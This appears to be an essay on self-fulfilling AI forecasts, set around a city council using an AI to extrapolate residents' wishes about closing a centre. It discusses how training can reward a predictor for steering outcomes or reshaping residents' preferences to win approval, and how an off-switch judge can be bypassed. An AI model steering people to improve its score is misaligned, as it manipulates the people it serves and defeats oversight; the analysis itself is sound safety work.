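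The AI in this example does better with B only because dissatisfaction is easier to forecast there; it has no preference between the plans themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the general concern that an AI that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions might have good reason to make the world more predictable.

### Would a pure predictor do this?

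All this assumes an AI that takes its own influence into account. In 2019, several AI researchers debated whether training would produce such an AI, after Abram Demski wrote a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine built only to predict.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling forecasts by default. A learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data, so it may learn that a box called the Predict-O-Matic exists and is often right without identifying that box as itself. A stock analyst can notice that publishing a column calling a share overvalued would lower its price, and can look for a column that would still be true after publication. But nothing requires an ordinary predictor to take that extra step. Its forecast can't be one of its own inputs, because the forecast doesn't exist until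 the calculation ends. If the machine tried to simulate itself in full, it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and might never finish.

Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models, and that a model that already contains the machinery for making predictions needn't store a second description of it to represent itself in the world. It could use the same machinery both to predict and to represent itself, which would give it the self-identification that Maxwell thought unlikely. Maxwell answered that being good at predicting one's own outputs is not the same as recognizing them as one's own, and the two didn't settle the disagreement.

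Lukas Finnveden's objection applies even if the machine has no self-awareness. If developers train it on past events, its forecasts can't change the answers, and Finnveden agreed with Maxwell about that case. If they let it forecast the future and train it on what happens next, a version that happens to make self-fulfilling forecasts will have less error, so training will favour it. Maxwell accepted that rewarding the machine for correct forecasts in this way could lead it to find self-fulfilling ones, but said the post was about ordinary supervised training. Finnveden worried that developers might think they were doing ordinary training when they were not.

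I think this distinction resolves most of the dispute, but two other replies show that the danger remains. Vanessa Kosoy described a machine that has no model of its own influence. It estimates how often A and B occur, then predicts each at that rate. When it predicts A, A happens 99 percent of the time. When it predicts B, B always happens. If it predicts A half the time, A occurs 49.5 percent of the time, so its estimate for A falls slightly. The estimate keeps falling until the machine predicts only B, even though it never compares A with B.

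Demski's example is a person who often does what the machine predicts. The first predictions make the person's behavior slightly more regular, the machine learns these regularities, and the behavior becomes more regular still. The person and the machine end up at a self-fulfilling prediction that neither was searching for. The same could happen to residents who ask an AI what they would want on reflection and take its answer as advice.

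### Remedies and what they cost

Suppose the chance of closure would be 50 percent if nobody heard a forecast, and the earlier formula holds for any announcement. The remedies would then produce different figures.

| Method | AI announces, in percent | True chance afterwards, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the accuracy of published forecasts | 100 | 80 |
| Publish the average of ten rival forecasters | 61.1 | 60.6 |
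| Ignore the forecast's own influence in training | 60 | 60 |
| Reward only forecasts that nobody reads | 50 | 55 |
| Ask for the response function and solve it separately | 60 | 60 |

Training usually adjusts a model by calculating how a slight change to it would change its error. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, examines training that does this while holding the outcome fixed, which ignores the forecast's influence on it. If the AI announces 100 percent and this raises the true chance from 60 to 80 percent, training moves the forecast down towards 80 and doesn't reward the AI for the rise. The forecast can settle only where it equals the true chance, which in this example is at 60 percent.

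This is equivalent to the partial-step search in the last section, so it may fail to settle when people react strongly. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the starting point determines which one training reaches. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, training that began at 50 percent would end at 10, and training that began at 70 would end at 90. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than having the AI choose, provided that there is only one self-consistent forecast and it is harmless, or that most of the self-consistent forecasts are harmless.

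Developers can undo this protection when they choose which trained model to keep. Suppose they train twenty versions this way, let each forecast real votes for a year and keep the one with the least error. That selection rewards steering even though the training did not. Some standard reinforcement learning methods, which try out forecasts and favour whichever scored best, also reward steering.

In a market where the public hears only the average forecast, each of ten forecasters has a tenth of the influence, so each gains little by exaggerating. This fails if the ten are copies of one model trained on their joint score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses zero-sum competition, in which one predictor's gain is another's loss. If residents hear only the first predictor, who announces 100 percent, and the correct answer is then 80, a rival who reports 80 wins because its error is smaller. Making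 the event more predictable helps both predictors, so neither gains an advantage from it. But this works only if the rival is good enough to know that the answer is 80.

**Unread forecasts.** Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals to have an AI predict only worlds that it can't influence. One way to do this is to hold a lottery after each forecast, with a one-in-twenty chance that the forecast is sealed. The council acts as though the sealed forecasts had never been made and scores the AI only on those, so the AI can't improve its scores by steering people.

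One drawback is that the AI learns to give the private figure, 50 percent, even though publishing it makes the true chance 55 percent. The council also has to do without a forecast whenever the lottery seals one, and the method only works with many comparable votes. A sealed forecast must go unused as well as unread. If the AI puts up the barriers based on a sealed forecast, it changes people's lives and can benefit from doing so. The month-long trial of real residents meets this condition if nobody acts on the predictions until the residents have given their final answers.

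**Asking for the whole response function.** The council could ask how likely closure would be if it announced 50 percent, or 60, or 70, and then use an ordinary program to find the figure that matches the likelihood it would produce. Boeken and colleagues proved that a correct forecast always exists if the question specifies everything through which the forecast could affect the outcome. In their example, a forecast of many cases in an epidemic leads to social distancing, which makes the forecast wrong. Separate forecasts of the number of cases with and without distancing can both be right.

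However, the AI may have no reason to give a correct answer even when one exists, as the false figure for plan A showed. Boeken and colleagues proved that this is a general problem with ordinary scoring rules, and they describe several solutions. One is to subtract an estimate of the outcome's unpredictability from the penalty, so that the AI is penalized only for the error in its forecast. That estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same announcement, and many more to be precise, but the city votes only once. Another is to choose the announcement by lottery, so that every answer has some chance of being tested, and to give answers that were unlikely to be drawn more weight in the score. The council would then sometimes have to publish a figure it expected to be false.

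A third way is to reward the AI according to how well the chosen plan turns out, and to add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to change which plan is chosen. The AI then has no reason to recommend the worse plan. But it now has a stake in the outcome, and the council needs to measure how good the outcome is in a way the AI can't influence.

**Separating the predictor from the program that acts.** Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take the opposite approach and try to give the predictor no incentive to influence outcomes. They would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its published forecasts. Developers also couldn't use results from deployment to choose among versions, which rules out the contest between twenty models. The predictor may still forecast the effects of publishing a figure,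 as it would any other fact about the world. A separate program, whose criteria people can inspect, decides what to release. If several forecasts would come true once published, that program picks one. If none would, it can choose the one that comes closest.

In the bank example, this means somebody has to write down that a 10 percent chance of a run is better than a 90 percent chance. That is better than using a scoring rule that rates the two equally, or letting the starting point settle the choice by accident. Writing the preference down lets the council see the power to steer, but doesn't reduce that power.

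The safety argument also covers less than the design does. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor by multiplying two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, and the factor by which training might increase that share. They argue that both are small but don't measure them. They leave out the safety of systems that act on the predictor's answers, which is the larger part of the problem for an AI that carries out verdicts. The consequences of a forecast also may enter the next model's training data, even though they can't reward the model that made the forecast. A second AI would then learn from residents whom the first AI's verdict had already changed.

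### When people come to endorse what was done to them

Suppose the AI closes the centre without announcing anything, and five years later 70 percent of residents say they are glad. Their answers don't prove that the verdict was right, so they aren't enough reason to reward the AI.

Mayli M. (2021), in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, describes an unconscious patient, Chris, whose tests predict a poor outcome. Doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and Chris dies. The prediction comes true whether or not Chris would have recovered with more treatment. A hospital that always followed such predictions could have a perfect record without learning whether any of its patients would have recovered. King and Mertens argue that we should be slower to excuse self-fulfilling predictions, even though a run of true predictions is normally a sign of a good predictor.

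Later approval can mislead in the same way. Suppose 70 percent of people would prefer a closed centre after five years of quiet streets, but 60 percent would prefer an open one after five years of traffic.

| What the AI does | Later prefer a closed centre, in percent | Later prefer an open centre, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the centre | 70 | 30 |
| Leaves it open | 40 | 60 |

Most people will endorse whichever verdict the AI enacts. Leaving the streets alone doesn't avoid the problem, since living with cars also shapes people's preferences. If 55 percent would prefer a closed centre even after five more years of traffic, the case for closure would be much stronger, because that majority would not depend on what the AI had done.

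How strongly approval suggests that a verdict was right depends on how likely people were to approve of a wrong one. Suppose a majority comes to approve of 90 percent of right verdicts and 85 percent of wrong ones. Someone who began with even odds that the verdict was right should become only about 51 percent confident after seeing approval. Regret is more informative because it follows 10 percent of right verdicts and 15 percent of wrong ones, so seeing it raises the chance that the verdict was wrong from 50 to 60 percent. This supports Yudkowsky's wish to count future regret in advance, but not counting future approval in the same way.

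The reasons for approval also matter. Some residents may have feared that the shops would go out of business and changed their minds when the shops survived, which is a good reason. But the idealized residents were supposed to know such things beforehand. If 54 percent of them favoured closure and 70 percent of actual residents approve five years later, either the briefing left something out or the other 16 points have another source. Residents may have got used to the closure, or opponents may have moved away. If 12 of every 100 residents were opponents who left, and 12 people who like quiet streets took their homes, approval would rise from 54 to 66 percent without anyone changing their mind. The council should therefore follow the original residents, including those who have left, and ask people who have lived under both arrangements.

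An AI rewarded for later approval would act on this confusion. Suppose 60 percent of idealized residents want plan A and 45 percent want plan B, but after five years A would have 75 percent approval and B would have 90, because B is easier to get used to or drives its critics away. The AI would carry out B. It would steer the residents, as a forecaster does by announcing 100 percent, but it would change what they want and not just how they vote. Bengio and colleagues see a version of this in current training on human feedback, which rewards a model's answers for their effects on the people who judge them.

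A safer procedure is for the AI to first tell the idealized residents how each plan would probably alter them, and ask whether they accept those changes as well as the plan. The AI also predicts whether the altered residents would regret the plan, and treats widespread regret as a reason to stop. If residents refuse beforehand, their predicted approval afterward can't override the refusal. This procedure would block some changes that everyone would later have been glad of, and it would let residents who grew up with the old arrangement veto a better one that others might have grown up with. How much weight to give the people whom a verdict would create is a moral question that evidence of residents' satisfaction can't settle.

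## Deciding whether to publish the verdict

Even if the AI has no reason to steer anyone, the council must still decide who may read its verdict. Suppose the AI has found that 54 percent of the idealized residents favour closing the city centre. Real residents may react to the figure if they hear it, but withholding it would prevent them from objecting before the closure. The council has four main options.

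| Option | Who can react before the barriers go up | Check that the council loses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the verdict and the reasons | Everyone | Seeing what residents would have said without a forecast |
| Publish only the reasons | Everyone, but only to the arguments | Outsiders testing whether the verdict follows from the reasons |
| Show the verdict to a few reviewers | The reviewers and anyone they tell | The knowledge of everyone else |
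| Keep the verdict secret until enactment | Nobody outside the project | Every objection that could have come in time |

Full publication gives the most people a chance to find a mistake. For example, a shopkeeper may notice that the traffic study left out the only road to a delivery yard. The council can also recover part of the lost check by leaving the AI's private figure sealed with a notary until after the decision. Auditors can then open it and see how far publication moved the vote.

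One advantage of publishing only the reasons is that a real resident who reads the traffic studies and changes sides is moving towards a view the extrapolation has already counted, because the idealized residents have read them too. This isn't true of someone who changes sides on hearing "54 percent". The weakness is that readers can guess the verdict. They will know which side won if the council prints nine arguments for closure and one against. Printing five of each would hide the verdict, but then readers couldn't tell why the AI reached it.

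A small panel can read everything, but its members may share the same blind spots and may leak what they read. Leaks happen even where the law forbids them. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) cites a survey in which 41 of 59 countries that allow exit polls banned publishing them before voting ended. In Germany, early publication can be punished with a fine of up to €50,000, yet exit polls from regional elections appeared on Twitter during the voting in August 2009.

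Secrecy prevents reactions only until the barriers appear. Even before then, people who know that an AI will act on its verdict can bet on what the verdict will be. If they do, the odds become a public forecast that the council doesn't control. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a $45 million bet that temporarily raised Donald Trump's odds on the betting site Polymarket in 2024. A developer who stood to gain from closure could try to raise its odds in the same way.

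Unofficial odds can also damage trust in an honest result. Fortune (2026) reports that during the count in Los Angeles's mayoral primary, online influencers accused officials of cheating Spencer Pratt out of the runoff, citing market odds that had favoured him to finish second. Residents who had seen odds of 80 percent for closure might likewise suspect fraud if the cars stayed.

### How voters react to forecasts

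Elections provide the best evidence of how a whole population responds to a published forecast, because sometimes one group of voters has heard the forecast and a similar group has not. The most recent case is the first round of Peru's presidential election, held on Sunday, 12 April 2026. Voting materials did not reach 13 polling places in southern Lima in time, so about 55,000 registered voters there had to wait until Monday to vote. By then two polling firms had published exit polls, and the first official results were out.

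*Information and voting* (Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra, 2026) compared these 13 places with 39 that voted on Sunday and closely resembled them in past votes, age, education and social conditions. The exit polls in the table show national vote shares. The last two columns are percentages of registered voters in the places compared.

| Candidate | Datum exit poll | Ipsos exit poll | Sunday vote | Change on Monday |
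|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimori | 16.5 | 16.6 | 14.2 | +0.8 |
| López Aliaga | 12.8 | 11.0 | 8.7 | +3.9 |
| Nieto | 11.6 | 10.7 | 9.7 | +11.2 |
| Belmont | 10.5 | 11.8 | 8.0 | −2.8 |
| Sánchez | 10.0 | 12.1 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| López Chau | 8.6 | 7.1 | 3.8 | −2.9 |
| Álvarez | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 | −4.4 |
| All others | 22.9 | 23.7 | 14.2 | −9.9 |

Fujimori led both exit polls, but her gain was small and could be due to chance. Nieto, who came third in one poll and fifth in the other, more than doubled his support. Many voters seem to have switched from candidates with no hope of reaching the runoff to one who still could, rather than simply backing the leader.

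The forecasts may not explain the whole shift. Monday was a working day, officials had made announcements about waiving the fine for not voting, and news reports had raised doubts about Belmont's health. Abstention may have risen by 5.8 points, though that estimate is fragile, so Monday's voters may have differed from the people who would have voted on Sunday.

Residents have no similar reason to switch in a yes-or-no vote on closure, since neither side can drop out of contention, but they do when choosing among trams, cycle lanes and pedestrian streets. If the AI published a forecast of 40, 35 and 25 percent for the three plans, supporters of the last one might move to their second choice, and the real vote could differ greatly from the forecast.

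The earlier examples also included residents who turned against closure because they resented the forecast. There is little evidence for that kind of backlash. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models and experiments, reports that tests have found no reliable tendency for people to move away from a source's opinion because they dislike the source or start out far from its opinion. A follow-up study found weak evidence of this, and only when strong disagreement coincided with an ideological difference. The slope of −1.5 in those examples is therefore hard to defend, unless people resent a machine's forecast of their considered views much more than they resent an ordinary opponent.

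Older natural experiments found that forecasts also affect who votes. Until 2005, voters in some of France's western overseas territories voted after the mainland's result had been announced on television. A reform that year moved their vote to the day before the mainland's. Morton and colleagues used the change to estimate that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner. But these voters knew that the election was practically over, which is more discouraging than an ordinary forecast.

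In 2017, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls while French polling stations were still open. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout then fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. A later analysis that used the 2022 election as a further comparison estimated the fall at 1.1 points.

Reactions can also reverse over time. British constituencies once voted on different days over a fortnight or more, so late voters knew the early results. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* finds that, on average over eight elections, the swing towards the eventual winner peaked about halfway through and then declined. In the paper's model, voters who know little about the parties at first take an early lead as a sign that better-informed people favour the leader. If the lead then grows very quickly, they infer that many others were also uninformed and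 copying, so they trust it less. A council that measures how people react to its first forecast may therefore know little about how they will react to its tenth.

Survey experiments can isolate a poll's effect better, but they usually measure what people say they will do. In *How election polls shape voting behaviour*, Dahlgaard and colleagues found a bandwagon effect in a nationally representative Danish sample and list studies with the same result from the Netherlands, France, Austria and Germany. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports that the effect is strongest when a party is gaining.

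In six British experiments with more than 14,000 people, Matthew Barnfield found that voters expect a party to do better if its poll share has recently risen than if it has stood at the same level all along, even when the rise is well within the margin of error. A council that publishes 52 percent and then corrects it to 54 may therefore produce a different reaction from one that publishes 54 straight away. That is a good reason to finish the calculation first and publish once.

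The laboratory results are mixed. Morton and colleagues describe an experiment in which later voters often abstained strategically but showed no bandwagon or underdog voting. *On Public Opinion Polls and Voter Turnout* combines laboratory elections with American governors' races from 1990 to 2005. In those races, the party ahead in the polls beat its predicted margin only where the electorate was closely divided. The city, at 54 percent, is close to that situation.

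Averaging these results into one slope for R would be a mistake because they measure different things, such as turnout, expectations, stated intentions and votes among many candidates. Most also compare hearing a forecast with hearing none, whereas estimating R requires knowing how the vote differs between a forecast of 52 and one of 58.

### Reactions that cancel out

Two of the strongest natural experiments found opposite effects. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical faults made some people vote after the first results had come out, and those voters shifted towards the leading candidates. In India, a ban on publishing polls took effect at different times in different states, and trailing parties did better where people could still see the polls. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) points out that both reactions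 can occur in the same electorate and mask each other in the total.

Suppose the AI publishes a forecast that 54 percent will vote for closure in a city of 100,000 voters. If 6,000 opponents of closure then join the leading side and 6,000 supporters leave it, the vote is still 54 percent. The forecast comes true and residents appear not to have reacted, although 12,000 of them changed sides. This balance is easily upset. If a scandal leads the 6,000 opponents to ignore the next forecast while the 6,000 supporters still react to it, closure gets 48 percent.

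Turnout can change the vote share even if nobody changes sides. If a forecast of 54 percent support persuades one in ten supporters and one in twenty opponents to stay at home, support among those who vote falls to 52.7 percent.

To separate the two reactions, Lammers and colleagues followed 1,007 Polish voters, who said how they planned to vote a month before the 2019 parliamentary election and later reported how they had voted. Low scores on a politics quiz best predicted a switch to a leading party, and concern about fairness best predicted a switch to a trailing one. Two experiments with simulated elections, in the United States and the European Union, confirmed that both factors cause switching. The researchers concluded that voters join the bandwagon less because they want to be with the winners than because they use a rule of thumb that the majority is usually right.

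If this carries over to the extrapolation, the idealized residents may react differently from the real ones. They know the subject thoroughly, so they have little need to copy the majority, but their knowledge gives them no reason to care less about fairness. Their response function could slope down while the real residents' slopes up, so a council that has measured one function shouldn't use it in place of the other.

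### Why a verdict about yourself is different

Unlike a poll, which reports how others intend to vote, an extrapolated verdict is a claim about what people themselves would want if they were wiser. A resident may accept it to avoid a month of reading, or may feel insulted by it, and election studies provide little evidence about either reaction. It is also harder to predict how much people will believe such a verdict, because nobody can check it against a real count.

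People's reactions also depend on what they can still do. The Peruvians who voted on Monday could still react by voting. If the AI acts on the idealized residents' verdict, a real resident who hears it can only complain, organise or leave.

The council could study these differences in its month-long trial. It could tell some participants the predicted result for the group, tell others their own predicted answer, and tell the rest nothing. It should record every person's answer before and after, so that shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out. The groups would need to be large. If the council compared only the final answers, with 200 people in each group, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about five points, which is small enough to detect a revolt but not a mild bandwagon effect. Reducing the error to one point would take 5,000 people in each group.

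### The case for silence

In his 2004 paper on CEV, Yudkowsky answers a reader who asked what happens if someone disagrees with it. He suggests that complete silence might be an appropriate response. He writes that people who argue with their own extrapolated volition are opposing a conclusion they would otherwise have reached, and "rationalizing counterarguments against a good answer". For example, a resident who would have come to like quiet streets might spend the month building a case against them just because the AI announced the conclusion first.

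He also feared the opposite reaction, in which people get used to consulting their volitions. He argued that they should invent their own philosophies, because otherwise the answer they get may one day be that consulting their volitions is the only way they know to answer a question. The extrapolation estimates what people would conclude by thinking, so it depends on people continuing to think for themselves.

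Deference on this scale would also make the test of self-consistency uninformative about what residents want. If residents adopt whatever figure the AI announces, then R(p) = p for every p, so every verdict passes the test. For example, if the AI announces that 20 percent will vote for closure, 20 percent will.

Another reason for secrecy is that people who know how the AI interprets them might try to manipulate the verdict. Yudkowsky wanted his own choices to count in the extrapolation, but he didn't want to understand their effect well enough to be tempted to manipulate the result. For example, a driver who knew that the AI gave extra weight to strong feelings might cultivate strong feelings to influence the verdict.

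The evidence on polls supports the fear that people will defer to the verdict more than the fear that they will react against it, especially since most people know little about what they would think after a month's study. But the studies followed reactions to opinions and parties over days or weeks, so they don't show what people would do after years of living with an AI that claims to know their better judgement.

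In the later account of CEV, Yudkowsky adds that people can agree on a procedure more easily when the AI has no answer yet, or doesn't tell them what it is. He imagines two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI with the other's number built in, but both could accept an AI that works out the number from the evidence. In the city, shopkeepers and cyclists might accept the extrapolation while each side hopes to win. Once the AI has announced 54 percent, the shopkeepers have a motive to find fault with the procedure.

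This is a strong argument for settling the procedure first but a much weaker one for hiding the result afterwards, because by then everybody has made a commitment that the council can enforce.

### Consent, mistakes and authority

Yudkowsky set a stricter standard for people who act on someone else's supposed wishes. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thought different precautions apply to a superintelligent AI, since it may extrapolate people's wishes far more reliably than a friend can. But a city council is made up of politicians, and its AI has no proven record of predicting what people would conclude on reflection. By Yudkowsky's standard, the council should at least let Fred hear the argument.

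He objected to an AI that argues with people or displays its reasoning, but he didn't call for silence about everything. In the same paper, he hoped that any background rules CEV created would be few enough for people to learn and clear enough for them to "understand, predict, and manipulate their world". Residents can't do that if they wake up to barriers in the street and have no idea when an AI might put up more.

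Withholding the verdict also hides mistakes. A few hundred angry readers will quickly find facts that a careful model may miss, such as the shopkeeper's delivery yard. Publishing also lets residents see whether the AI asked the right question. Someone who wants closure only at weekends will notice that nobody offered that option.

The council chose the ballot over the survey because it wanted permission to act. If it keeps the result secret, residents must take its word that it has permission. Yudkowsky wrote that a CEV has no moral authority and that people have no obligation to change their opinions to match it. If he is right, the council can't answer its critics by citing the verdict, even after publishing it, and must defend the decision with reasons that residents can examine.

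Much of this conflict is about timing, so the council can answer many of the objections by publishing in stages. Before running the extrapolation, it publishes the question, the evidence and the rule for acting. After running it, the council publishes the main reasons on each side, invites factual corrections, and reruns the extrapolation if one proves correct. Then it publishes the verdict once, with a date for the barriers and time for a legal challenge. It should say in advance that it can reopen the verdict because of new facts but not because of a shift in the polls, unless it has decided to act on public rather than private support.

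This has drawbacks. Opponents will present objections of every kind as factual corrections, and an official will have to decide which ones qualify. In an emergency there may be no time for stages. For something as large as CEV, the published reasons might be too hard for anyone to follow, in which case people could react to the announcement but would have little chance of finding errors.

### The Last Judge

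Yudkowsky's Last Judge is an extreme form of review. One person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, looks at the outcome the AI predicts and returns a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. In 2004 Yudkowsky was unsure whether a sound theory of safe AI would require such a judge.

The judge's main difficulty is that even a good future would contain something shocking. Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. In the later account, ancient Greeks inspect the future their AI has planned and are horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle. They will put the battles back if they can edit the plan, but if they refuse to look at it, they may miss a programming error that turns their world into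 paperclips.

A single yes or no is a compromise between these dangers. The judge can stop a disaster but can't write their own preferences into the verdict. As Yudkowsky put it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Bits are a rough measure of someone's influence over a plan, so a person who can choose among sixteen versions has log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Yudkowsky would have let the programmers try about three procedures, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and regarded anyone who needed more as incompetent.

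The arrangement also limits feedback, because only one person sees the verdict. Residents learn only whether the AI is going ahead, so they have no figure to join or resist. The programmers must learn equally little from a refusal, or they could adjust the procedure until the judge accepted its verdict. The later account suggests putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. A city council could use a sealed report and a confidentiality agreement instead.

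Repeated attempts undo much of this protection. Suppose every version of a procedure has a serious flaw, and the judge catches such flaws 90 percent of the time. The chance that a flawed version gets through is 10 percent after one attempt, 27 percent after three and 72 percent after twelve. In the later account, Yudkowsky warns that if a project needed a dozen tries, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

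The AI can tell the idealized residents about the judge, as it can about the rule for acting, without creating a loop. Knowing about the judge may still change their answers, because people who expect somebody else to catch a mistake may take less care to avoid one.

### Cederborg's objection

Thomas Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that an off switch doesn't make it less urgent to work out what the AI should aim at. He criticizes a version of the proposal in which the judge is an extrapolated person, but several of his points also apply to an ordinary human judge. The switch may fail. Reckless developers who are sure of their goal may remove it. Careful developers may disable it after it has stopped the AI several times, because they think the switch is malfunctioning and fear that a rival will launch something worse.

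The most distinctive part of the argument supposes that the switch works perfectly. The developers mean to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they make a subtle mistake about what a human mind is, so they extrapolate something that only resembles him. The resulting judge is clever enough to realize that it doesn't come from a human, so it feels it has no right to veto a human project, and it approves a terrible plan. Steve doesn't object because he never understood the flaw, and the AI doesn't object because the flawed definition is its goal.

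Cederborg objects to an obvious fix, requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it, because this favours minds that benefit from the procedure or fail to see what is wrong with it. A judge who understood the flaw would disapprove and so be ruled out. The same risk applies to any verdict that counts as sound because the people it produces endorse it.

Choosing a living human as the judge, as Yudkowsky first described, avoids the confusion about Steve, but it doesn't ensure that the judge understands the plan. Yudkowsky never offered the judge as a substitute for a good goal. His general rule in 2004 was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do, so he and Cederborg agree more than the title of Cederborg's post suggests.

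Yudkowsky has since accepted another of Cederborg's criticisms, which shows how a flaw in the goal can escape attention. It concerns a proposal by Bostrom in which people's representatives bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose 1 percent of people would use that power to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the others, the expected value of refusing a deal is then

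0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

That is worse than getting nothing, so the 1 percent can demand everything in exchange for doing no harm. In 2023 Yudkowsky added to his account that anyone who can't reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Cederborg compares the off switch to a seatbelt, which helps a sensible driver but endangers one who believes it makes crashes harmless. He allows that a Last Judge could prevent some disasters. That seems right, since a judge would probably stop a plan to demolish the city centre. But a judge who looks at a picture of quiet, pleasant streets can't tell whether 54 percent of the idealized residents wanted them or only 48 percent.
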